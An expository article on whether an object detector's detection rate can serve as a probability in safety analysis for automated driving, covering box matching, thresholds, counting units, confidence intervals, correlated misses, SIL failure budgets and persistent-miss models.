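# Detection rate as a safety probability in object detection

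## What an object detector reports and what its detection rate counts

An object detector is software that finds the things in a camera image or a laser scan and names what each one is. Driverless cars use detectors to list nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and driver-assistance systems, trains and mobile robots use them too. Engineers score a detector by comparing its list with reference labels, called the ground truth, which people have usually drawn by hand. The detection rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of the labelled objects that the detector found and named correctly.

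A safety engineer would like to read this share as a probability, because risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. If a detector misses one pedestrian in twenty, the engineer might enter 5% as the chance of the first step towards a collision. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* goes some way in this direction by describing a detection score from driving research as directly supporting safety. Whether such a reading holds depends first on what the engineers counted, and they have more choices than the plain definition suggests.

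### From sensor to brakes

*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes how an automated vehicle gets from sensor data to driving decisions. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw data. Perception software turns each frame (one image or scan) into a list of perceived objects. Each entry gives the object's position, rotation and dimensions, which together define a box, and its class, such as vehicle or pedestrian. Detectors usually also attach a confidence score between 0 and 1. The planner is the software that uses this list to choose the vehicle's path and speed, and the vehicle brakes or steers accordingly.

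The detector's list can be wrong in four ways. It can omit a real object (a miss), include an object that is not there (a false alarm), give an object the wrong class (a misclassification), or give an object the right class but the wrong position or size.

Many systems put a tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects from earlier frames, between the detector and the planner. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a case in which a car approaches a stopped car. One missed frame does no harm in this case, because the tracker drops the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. Five further misses then lead to a crash.

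*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents the complete processing chain of SMIRK, a prototype pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object, the software calculates the time-to-collision, which is the time until the car and the object meet if both keep their present motion. If it is below four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for a pedestrian. Two checks then reject images unlike the training data and physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes, at full force, only if a detection passes both checks. The network's detection rate describes only one step in this chain, and the network never gets to look for a pedestrian the radar has missed.

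### Matching boxes to real objects

A predicted box almost never coincides exactly with the labelled one, so engineers need a rule for when the two belong together. The older rule uses overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area or volume that the two boxes share by the area or volume that they cover together:

IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|

D is the detector's box and G is the ground-truth box. The IoU is 1 when the boxes are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. Under a convention that Piazzoni and colleagues cite, a car counts as detected if the IoU is at least 0.7, and a pedestrian if it is at least 0.5.

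The same position error reduces overlap more for a small object than for a large one. If a pedestrian's box is 0.6 m square, seen from above, and the detector places its box 0.6 m to one side, the IoU is zero and the pedestrian counts as missed. The same error along the length of a 4.5 m car leaves an IoU of about 0.76, and the car counts as found. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, therefore matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The pedestrian in this example counts as missed at the first limit and found at the other three. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that this separates finding an object from judging its exact extent, for which lidar points are often too sparse. A match also requires both boxes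 to have the same class.

Neither rule measures what matters to a driver, and *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) objects that both treat many kinds of error alike. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, gives the example of a detector that boxes only the rear end of a long truck. The box's centre is too far from the truck's and the overlap is too small, so the truck counts as a miss and the box as a false alarm, although the rear end is the part that matters to the car behind. Borg and colleagues found similar cases in their own test, where boxes with an IoU of 0.3 or 0.4 counted as errors even though braking would have been right.

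The detection rate also depends on which objects the ground truth includes. According to Hoss, whether a test should count a cyclist hidden behind a truck, or a pedestrian beyond the sensor's range, depends on whether it covers the software alone or the hardware too. In nuScenes, annotators label an object only if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it, so an object that neither sensor registered is left out of the ground truth and cannot count as a miss.

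### The confidence threshold

A detector produces many candidate boxes with low scores, and engineers discard those below a chosen confidence threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Two fractions describe the result. With TP for correct detections, FN for real objects without a correct detection and FP for reported boxes that match no real object:

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

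precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection* (Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues, 2026) compared four lidar detectors on scans recorded from a bicycle, all with the same thresholds, a score of at least 0.3 and a match within 2 m. Some reported few false pedestrians but missed more real ones, and others did the reverse. *RAMS* (2026) tested three versions of a camera detector on the same street images from the KITTI dataset. From the smallest version to the largest, the detection rate for pedestrians and cyclists rose from 24.2% to 41.2% to 59.0%, while precision fell from 61.9% to 52.2% to 33.7%.

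Finkbeiner and colleagues hold that missing a pedestrian or cyclist is worse for safety than a false alarm. That is plausible for a vehicle that drives itself, but Borg and colleagues take a more nuanced view of a system that assists a human driver. The driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but nobody can undo a sudden, needless emergency stop. Borg and colleagues set their threshold at 0.448, aiming for at most one false alarm per thousand images. They count false alarms per image because there is no natural way to count the places where a detector correctly reports nothing. Within 80 m, on the images reserved for the final test, adding the check for unfamiliar images cut false alarms from 330 to 23, but it raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972 and lowered the detection rate from 99.9% to 98.0%.

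Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found a more severe form of the same trade-off when they filtered a lidar detector's boxes by uncertainty. The thresholds that kept wrong boxes within the limit after a change of conditions also removed most of the correct ones, and the planner does not receive the cars in those rejected boxes.

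A detection rate therefore applies to one threshold, which should be the one the vehicle will use. Benchmarks mostly publish other measures, such as average precision (AP), which summarises precision over the range of detection rates produced by varying the threshold. The nuScenes Detection Score, listed in the OECD catalogue, gives half its weight to AP, averaged over classes and distance limits, and the rest to errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the matched boxes. The score is useful for ranking detectors, but it is not the probability of any event on the road.

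### Proportions, odds and wrong classes

Suppose a recording contains 1,000 labelled road users. The detector gets 950 right, misses 30, and finds 20 but misclassifies them, for example a cyclist as a car. The detection rate is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%.

The odds are the ratio of successes to failures, which differs from the proportion of successes. With 950 successes and 50 failures, the odds are 19 to 1, meaning one failure in every 20 objects, not one in 19. A proportion p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). The two differ most when p is close to 1, where 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 and 99.9% to 999 to 1. If a risk calculation requires a probability, the proportion is the correct input.

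If an object given the wrong class still counts as found, the same detector finds 970 of 1,000 objects, which is 97%, or about 32 to 1. The failure share drops from 5% to 3% only because the counting rule changed. Neither rate counts false alarms. If wrong classes count as errors, raising the number of false alarms from 50 to 5,000 cuts precision from 93% to 16% but leaves the detection rate at 95%.

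Hoss notes that both ways of treating a wrong class are in use. Under the strict one, the cyclist labelled as a car counts as a miss among cyclists and a false alarm among cars. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) points out that a false negative (FN in the formula) can come from a wrong class, a badly placed box, both, or no box. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, separates these causes. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) applies TIDE, counting real objects for complete misses and predicted boxes for all other errors, so the categories are not shares of one total.

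A detector assigns confidence scores only to the boxes it predicts, so an object it misses has no score. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates an error probability for each predicted box, so its estimates also exclude missed objects.

How a detection rate should count an object reported as the wrong class depends on the planner. Piazzoni and colleagues ask how much it matters if a car brakes for a "pedestrian" who is really a cyclist. Often it will matter very little. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray study a model car that must stop at a crosswalk for a waiting pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. For that car, labelling a pedestrian as an obstacle is as bad as missing the pedestrian. The researchers record detections in a confusion matrix, a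 table with a column for each true class and a row for each reported class, plus a row named "empty" for misses. Dividing a column by its total gives, for example, the shares of real pedestrians that the detector reported as pedestrians, as obstacles or not at all. They use these shares as probabilities in a model of the car's behaviour.

### Frames, objects and encounters

Most published rates count object-frames, where an object-frame is one object in one frame. Annotators of nuScenes label two frames per second, so a parked car that stays in view for a whole 20-second scene contributes about 40 object-frames, and a child who crosses the road in two seconds contributes about four. The parked car therefore counts about ten times as much as the child in the detection rate.

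The detection rate depends on whether objects or frames are counted. Badithela and colleagues ran an older camera detector, trained on a different dataset, on 85 nuScenes scenes. Within 10 m it found 31 of 152 labelled pedestrians, or 20%. But a car that stops for one pedestrian stops for the whole group, so they also counted frames. In 81 frames pedestrians were the only labelled objects at that range, and the detector reported a pedestrian in 22 of them, or 27%. The rate also depends on how it is averaged. If the detector misses the only car in one frame and finds all nine in the next, its rate is 90% over all cars but 50% as a mean of the two frames.

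Counting whole objects instead of labels can change the detection rate much more. Suppose the 1,000 labels in the worked example belong to 40 pedestrians, each labelled in 25 frames, again with 50 failures. If the failures are all the frames of two pedestrians, the detector found 38 of 40, which is still 95%. If the failures are spread over all 40 pedestrians, with one or two each, the rate is 100% when a pedestrian has to be detected at least once and 0% when they have to be detected in every frame. Real data can be close to the first case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites a tracker that missed 24.4% of object-frames and largely lost 21.9% of the objects it should have followed, which suggests that its misses fell mostly on the same objects.

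An encounter is a single meeting with an object, from when it comes into range until the vehicle has passed it. A cyclist whom a bus overtakes three times is one object and three encounters. The encounter is the natural unit for safety because each one ends with or without a collision. SMIRK's figures differ depending on the unit. On the developers' test images within 80 m, the network found 101,320 pedestrians. Borg and colleagues divide this by all 105,588 images, including those with no pedestrian, and get 96.0%. Dividing by the 101,493 pedestrians present gives 99.8%. In 25 simulated encounters, the complete system braked every time at the first possible frame, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of these, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m ahead, and the brakes had barely begun to slow the car before the collision.

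The gap can also be in the opposite direction. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) simulated emergency-braking tests from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, at a range of speeds. The car had to detect the person in three consecutive frames before it could brake, and a collision counted as avoided if the car then had enough room to stop.

| Simulated encounter | Frames in which the car detected the person | Encounters without a collision |
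|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles | 13.97% | 65.63% |
| Cyclist crosses from behind a wall | 5.12% | about 33% |
| Cyclist rides ahead in the same direction | 89.20% | 100% |

Parked vehicles or a wall hid the person for much of the first two tests, and those frames lower the detection rate whether or not the car still had time to react. At a detection rate of 14% per frame, two of the three encounters ended safely. The outcome depended on when the detections came. At 60 km/h, the car first detected the crossing cyclist about 1.5 seconds too late for braking to prevent the collision.

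## When a detection rate is a probability

The choice of unit determines what a detection rate measures in a test. A risk calculation uses the probability of detecting objects that the vehicle has yet to meet, and inferring that probability from the test rate requires five assumptions. The first is that the engineers have defined the population of objects that the rate describes, and the second is that their test sample represents that population. The third is that the trials are independent, so a miss on one does not make a miss on the next more likely. The fourth is that the labels are correct, and the fifth is that the detector on the road is the one the engineers tested.

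It may seem odd that software has a failure probability at all. A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, which means that the same image always produces the same output, right or wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains where chance comes in, using a network that looks for No Entry signs from a taxiing aircraft. The network's response to each image is fixed, but nobody knows which image will come next. If each possible input x turns up in use with probability P(x), then

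P(failure) = Σ F(x) · P(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum is the share of wrong responses in the long run. For misses, x runs over the inputs that contain an object the detector should find, and one minus the detection rate is an estimate of the sum.

### What a test sample can show

Suppose all five premises hold, and let p be the probability that the detector misses an object. The number of misses k in a test on n objects then follows the binomial distribution:

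P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k objects out of n. The natural estimate of p is k/n, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the earlier example, 50 failures among 1,000 road users give an estimate of 5% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 3.6% to 6.4%.

This shortcut is unreliable when misses are few, which is the case that matters most for safety. With no misses, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the test proved the detector perfect. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial formula directly. Its upper end is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer misses is 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which the chance of k or more misses is 2.5%. For 50 misses in 1,000, the interval runs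 from 3.7% to 6.5%.

A cautious engineer calculates risk using the lower end of the interval around the detection rate. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, does this for a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs. The detection rate is 98%, but the calculation uses 96%, the lower end of a 95% interval.

When a test has no misses, the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on the miss probability. If the miss probability is p, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so if a detector misses none of 300 objects, its miss probability is at most 1% with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

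The rule also shows how quickly testing becomes impractical. To support a miss probability of one in a million at 95% confidence, a detector must complete 3 million independent trials without a miss. The requirement rises to 4.7 million trials if it misses once and 6.3 million if it misses twice. The test images for the SMIRK emergency brake contain 101,493 pedestrians, about a thirtieth of 3 million, and many of these are the same simulated pedestrian in successive frames. The encounters that matter most are also rare on real roads.

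Testing can support more modest claims. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of a component that has to recognise stop signs. Showing with 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.2% of them requires fewer than 149 misses on 100,000 test images with stop signs. The measured miss rate therefore has to be about a quarter below the claimed rate. The calculation treats every image as an independent trial.

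### Which objects, and in what mix

A detection rate is a probability only for a particular population, such as pedestrians within 40 m of the car on city streets by day. Kläs and colleagues use stop signs on public roads in Germany as their population. Leaving the population vague is most misleading when the detector is much better at some objects than at others. Suppose it misses 1% of adults and 20% of children. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, it misses 2.9% of pedestrians. Outside a school, where half of them are children, the same detector misses 10.5%.

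The test sample must therefore have the same mix of cases as the road. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, makes the general point that a product's reliability always depends on the environment it is used in. A program may do much better or worse on one selection of cases than on another, and he knew of no way to calculate its reliability on one from its reliability on the other.

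Even small differences between past and future inputs can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the two have identical distributions, and give an example of why "very similar" is not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a special combination of inputs, in which it no longer does its normal job. If that combination is absent from the operating record but a new user's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will keep failing, however long and clean the record. Since a camera never records the same image twice, the requirement can only mean that test images and future images are drawn from the same distribution, and nobody can prove that this will hold on next year's roads.

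Kläs and colleagues deal with this by pricing it in. Let q be the probability that the component is working outside the conditions the test represents, for instance because the car has crossed into France or because Germany has redesigned its stop signs. No test covers those cases, so they assume that the component always fails in them:

p(total) ≤ p(tested) · (1 − q) + q

With q at 0.05%, the test has to show a miss probability of 0.15% instead of 0.2%. The formula accounts for the car leaving the tested conditions, but the estimate of q comes partly from expert judgement, and no amount of testing can bring the total below q. For a claim of one in a million, the experts would have to be sure that the car leaves the tested conditions less than once in a million uses.

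### Ten thousand frames of a hundred objects

Independence is the premise that object-frames most clearly violate. Two images of the same cyclist, taken half a second apart, show the same clothes against much the same background. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* gives experimental and theoretical evidence that the inputs on which a program fails tend to form contiguous regions. So when successive inputs are similar, a program that has just failed is more likely than usual to fail again.

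Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let m be the number of frames per object, and let ρ be the correlation between the results in two frames of the same object. It is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if the detector either finds an object in every frame or misses it in every frame. The number of independent trials that would carry the same information is

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

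Suppose a test set has 10,000 object-frames from 100 objects, with 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same object. At a miss rate of 5%, a detector that misses an object in one frame then has a 52.5% chance of missing it in another. The divisor is 50.5, so the 10,000 object-frames are equivalent to about 198 independent trials. An engineer who treats them all as independent will report a detection rate of 95% with a margin of 0.4 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 3 points.

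Recording more frames of the same objects hardly helps. If the camera runs twice as fast and delivers 20,000 object-frames, the effective number rises from 198 to 199, and it can never exceed 200 with the same 100 objects. Filming another 100 objects doubles it. If the detector misses nothing in 10,000 object-frames, a naive rule of three puts the miss probability below 0.03%. But the correlation can't be estimated without any misses, so the safe course is to count only the 100 objects, which raises the bound to 3%.

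Objects are also clustered. All objects in a scene share the same weather and light, and all scenes in a city share its street furniture and traffic. The 1,000 scenes in the nuScenes dataset come from two cities, so they are a sample of two for an engineer who wants to know how a detector would perform in a third city.

The mistake appears in the safety literature. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues start with a pedestrian detector that scores 90.2% and have it vote over three frames, requiring at least two detections. They calculate that the score would rise to 97.3% if the frames were independent. But if the detector sees the pedestrian either in all three frames or in none, the score stays at 90.2%. Their starting figure is also an average precision, which is not the probability of detecting a pedestrian.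 Measurements are needed to show how long runs of misses last in practice.

### Labels and updates

Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection, meaning that the record contains every failure that occurred. In object detection, this depends on the labels. If the annotators overlook an object and the detector misses it too, the test records no failure. Both are quite likely to miss the same objects, because some, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, are hard for both to spot.

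Objects that annotators overlook can make a measured detection rate too high, which matters much more when the rate is very high. If annotators overlook one object in a thousand, a measured rate of 95% is at most about 0.1 percentage points too high. But even if the detector finds every labelled object in a test with millions of them, its true miss probability could still be one in a thousand. Errors in the other direction, such as a label on a shadow, make the detector look worse than it is. Kläs and colleagues call label correctness one of the most pressing issues in practice.

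The last premise is that the detector stays the same. Littlewood conservatively advises treating a program as new after a fix and counting only the experience gained since, because a bad fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* likewise counts a long operating record only if nobody updated the software during it. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, add that the hardware must also be the same.

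Retraining a learned detector is such a change, and so is setting a new confidence threshold. Retraining on the missed objects also affects how the detector handles other objects, because it adjusts weights that the network uses for all objects. If the engineers then test again on the same images, they no longer have a fresh sample. They chose the new version partly because it does well on those images, so its detection rate there will tend to be higher than on new images.

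### The detector's own confidence

The detection rate gives the chance that the detector reports a real object. A box's confidence score is a different quantity, meant to indicate how likely a reported box is to be right.

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct boxes, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Raw scores are often not calibrated. Boschmann, Bakhshande and Söffker (2023), in *Complementary object detection*, compared four lidar detectors on nuScenes and found that the scores did not correspond to any transparent measure and that their characteristics differed between detectors. They sorted the boxes by score, calculated the share that was correct at each level, and fitted a curve that converts a raw score into that share, so that converted scores have the same meaning for every detector.

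Even perfect calibration does not determine the detection rate. Suppose a detector reports 500 boxes, all with a score of 0.9, and 450 of them are correct. Its calibration is perfect, but if there were 1,000 real objects, its detection rate is 45%. Boschmann and colleagues encountered this problem when they combined their detectors. Where one detector reported an object and a second reported nothing, the second had no score to convert. They fitted a separate curve for the second detector, which gives the detection rate at each distance, and used one minus that rate.

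Calibration can make a network's confidence match, on average, the real probability that a prediction is right. But the match holds for the population on which the engineers fitted the calibration curve, so it depends on the same premises as the detection rate. Si and colleagues go too far in holding that confidence cannot match this probability because it only reflects how well the input fits the learned function.

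Fraunhofer IKS adjusts the detection rate for calibration. Its sign-recognition network has a Brier score of 0.004, where 0 is perfect. The score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The institute combines this score with the uncertainty from the sample size, which lowers its cautious estimate from 96% to about 95%. The one-point reduction is a safety margin rather than a measured loss, because with a fixed threshold and correct labels, the network recognised 470 of the 480 signs regardless of how well its scores were calibrated.

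### A share of the failure budget

Safety engineers have long worked with permitted failure probabilities. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function whose failure would do more harm generally needs a higher level. The standard limits the probability of failure per demand for functions that act only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown, and dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously.

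The rule of three converts each limit into an amount of failure-free experience. Every level covers a range of failure rates, so the amount required depends on which end of the range is to be proved. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the lenient end, while the standard's table, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, uses the strict end. All hours in the table below are for 95% confidence.

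| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, lenient end | Failure-free hours, strict end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 3 billion |

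Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The first figure matches the strict end of the SIL 1 range and the second matches the lenient end of the SIL 4 range, so the levels look closer together than they are. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night would take about three and a half years to collect 3 million hours and about 342 years to collect 300 million, and it would have to start again after every software update.

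Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, propose a different approach for learned software. They observe that training a model is a form of curve fitting, like drawing a straight line through data points. The result can be wrong because the type of curve is wrong or because the data do not represent later use. Even without these problems, the fitted values carry some error because they come from a limited sample. A learned model therefore has a failure probability. IEC 61508 already sets a limit on dangerous random failures, which engineers normally apply to hardware, and Braband and Schäbe argue that the model's failures should count towards that limit too.

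Their worked example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" according to a single measurement. A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten. They give half of this, 0.05, to the hardware and half to the learned model. The model's half has to cover two things:

0.05 = α + 2γ

Here α is the probability that the program classifies a left object as a right one, which is the dangerous error in the example. The program estimates the average and spread of the left objects from a sample, so the calculation of α uses the unfavourable end of a confidence interval for each. Each interval has a probability γ of missing the true value, so γ counts twice in the total. One possible split is 0.025 for α and 0.0125 for γ, for a total of 0.05.

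Under this scheme, if each encounter is one demand, a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians uses up the model's whole share of the failure limit at SIL 1 and leaves nothing for statistical uncertainty. At SIL 4, the limit for hardware and software together is one failure in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, put the error probability of learned models on common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures against errors.

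Braband and Schäbe do not claim to have solved the problem. Their example assumes that the measurements are normally distributed, which is far from true of camera images. They also concede that counting errors is not enough, because some errors matter more than others. For now, they see two options: give the learned model no safety-critical task, or have a simpler conventional system with the required SIL check its decisions and block the dangerous ones.

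### Random or systematic

The proposal conflicts with the distinction between random and systematic failures that is made throughout the safety standards. A random failure, such as a relay wearing out or radiation disrupting a memory chip, happens at an unpredictable time but at a rate engineers can measure. A systematic failure results from a design mistake and recurs whenever the same circumstances do. IEC 61508 classifies all software failures as systematic. It sets numerical limits for random hardware failures but prescribes development and testing methods for software. DO-178C, the main guideline for aircraft software, likewise warns against treating its software levels as failure rates.

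Khlaaf (2023) defends the distinction in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* and extends it to learned models. Hardware engineers know what each part should do and how often it breaks. Software fails because of how people designed it. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and would distract from the design problems that cause the failures. Khlaaf thinks the problem is worse for learned models because they are larger, more complex and harder to predict.

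Chance plays a part in training a detector, but once its weights are fixed, it gives the same answer to the same image every time on the road. Some of those who want to quantify the failures of learned models weaken their case by treating the model itself as random. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that such models are stochastic by nature and therefore subject to random errors, and Braband and Schäbe write of random behaviour of the software itself.

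Littlewood had already given a better argument in 2000. The word "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure once the triggering input arrives, but not when that input will arrive, which is as uncertain for a design fault as for a worn-out relay. Ladkin and Littlewood expressed the argument mathematically, using a function that is 1 for every input the program handles correctly and 0 for every other input. The function is fixed, but if the inputs arrive at random and independently, its outputs still behave like tosses of a biased coin.

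On this view, a learned model needs no special category. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) compares it to a hardware part whose failure probability varies with temperature. Kläs and colleagues point out that the limits in the standards apply to a whole safety function, and that design faults contribute to its failures whether or not anyone counts them. Counting them makes particular sense for learned components, because some faults almost certainly remain and good methods exist for estimating how often they will cause failures.

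Daniels and Tudor object that the probability of failure is rarely constant, and they give two examples. In one, a program counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successes in a row. In the other, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and fail the next day.

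The leap-year program does have a failure probability, though, since it fails on one day in 1,461. Applying the rule of three to 35,040 hours gives an upper bound about eight times lower than the true rate, because the hours were not a random sample of the four-year cycle. The example is an argument only against careless use of the method, but it is still a serious warning for driving, where a test programme that ends in October contains no snow.

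The counter's problem is memory, which many perception systems also have in the form of a tracker. Ladkin and Littlewood propose choosing a larger trial. If a system returns to the same starting state after each task, the whole sequence of inputs during a task can count as one input, and the sequences can be independent even though the moments within them are not. For a vehicle, the larger trial is roughly an encounter, provided the software carries nothing over to the next.

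Whether testing is infeasible, as Khlaaf claims, therefore depends on the failure rate to be shown. Showing that a component misses at most 0.2% of stop signs takes a large but ordinary test. Showing a rate of one dangerous failure in a billion hours by testing is infeasible, and even Littlewood, who defends the use of probabilities, agrees. The replies do not refute Khlaaf's other point, that a miss rate of 0.2% does not show whether the misses are scattered at random or are all signs with a sticker on them. An engineer would know what to fix only in the second case. Adler and Klaes would have developers use an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim, to show both that they have reduced failures as far as is reasonably practicable and that the remaining probability meets a set target.

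Aviation may be moving the same way. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components in addition to the usual rules on development. In the No Entry example, the safety assessment allows a probability of 2 in 10,000 per flight for the network's misses. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 15,000 independent flights without such a failure.

Standards bodies have started to cover learned software. ISO/PAS 8800, an ISO document on AI in road vehicles, lists "output insufficiencies" of AI in its scope, alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. A missed pedestrian belongs in the first category. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. BSI, the British standards body, has posted a draft of the next edition that applies directly to one class of AI techniques and, with additional requirements, to a second class. The 61508 Association's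 *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition will also revise the annex in part 7 that contains the table of failure-free hours. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists that part as still in development, with the close-of-voting stage dated 13 November 2026.

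## Misses that persist from frame to frame

Clustered misses weaken the evidence from a test and are more dangerous on the road than the same number of scattered misses. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) is 40 m behind a stationary one. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a constant deceleration of v² / 2d, here 2.4 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the detector misses the stationary car for one second and the moving car keeps its speed, 26 m remain and the required deceleration rises to 3.7 m/s². After two seconds, 12 m remain and the car needs 7.9 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road.

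At ten frames per second, a two-second gap is 20 misses in a row. If the same 20 misses were each followed by a detection, each would delay braking by only 1.4 m, and the planner could correct at the next detection.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated the five-miss limit in the stopped-car case described earlier. The moving car is braking comfortably from 40 km/h. In the worst case, the stopped car disappears from the planner's list when it is 19.65 m away, and the planner accelerates because it has nothing to brake for. After five frames (0.48 seconds) of acceleration, even maximum braking can't prevent a collision. The tracker compensates for nine misses before it drops the stopped car, so a collision takes at least 14 misses in a row. Two separate gaps of nine frames do no harm, even though they contain 18 misses, because the tracker compensates for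 both.

### A two-state model

The simplest model of persistent misses has two states for each object, detected and not detected. Let a be the probability that the detector misses an object in the next frame if it has detected it in this one, and b the probability that it detects an object in the next frame if it has missed it in this one. The model is a Markov chain, which means that the next state depends only on the present one. Two quantities follow from a and b:

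long-run detection probability = b / (a + b)

mean gap length = 1 / b frames

The first formula holds because an object must enter and leave the detected state equally often. The second holds because every missed frame has the same chance b of being the last in its gap. Engineers can estimate both probabilities from a recording by counting how often a miss follows a detection and how often a detection follows a miss.

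Two detectors can both detect objects in 90% of frames but have very different chances of a long run of misses. If the first detector's misses are independent, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9. If the second detector has a 0.9 probability of missing again after each miss, b is 0.1 and a is about 0.011. The probability of ten misses in a row, starting at a given frame, is 0.1¹⁰ for the first detector and 0.1 × 0.9⁹ for the second.

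| | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| Mean gap | 1.1 frames | 10 frames |
| Mean run of detections between gaps | 10 frames | 90 frames |
| Ten misses in a row from a given frame | 1 in 10 billion | about 4% |
| At least one run of ten misses in 50 frames | about 4 in a billion | about 19% |

At ten frames per second, fifty frames last five seconds, roughly the length of an approach to a stopped car. The second detector would fail to detect the object for a full second in almost one in five approaches, even though its detection rate is the same as the first detector's.

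Real sensors behave more like the second detector. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) give physical reasons in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. A surface that reflects little light, a gust of rain or a low sun affects many measurements in a row, often for a few seconds. Slower changes, such as those in the weather, raise or lower the error rate for minutes or hours. An error in a single measurement is usually harmless, because many assistance systems react only to information that stays consistent over several measurements. But they warn that an engineer who ignores the dependence between errors may severely underestimate the chance of even two in a row.

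The two-state model also has a weakness, because it treats a gap that has already lasted 50 frames as just as likely to end in the next frame as one that has just begun. But a detector that has missed a car 50 times in a row probably cannot recognise that car. This problem also arises in Salay and colleagues' own example. They tested a lidar detector on frames with a car directly ahead, and it missed the car in about 5% of them. To allow for the limited sample, they raised the miss rate to 6.7% in ordinary scenes and 11% in crowded ones. They then assumed that misses were independent and calculated the chance of missing the car in at least 14 of the 55 frames of an approach. Averaged over both kinds of scene, it was about 1 in 10,000.

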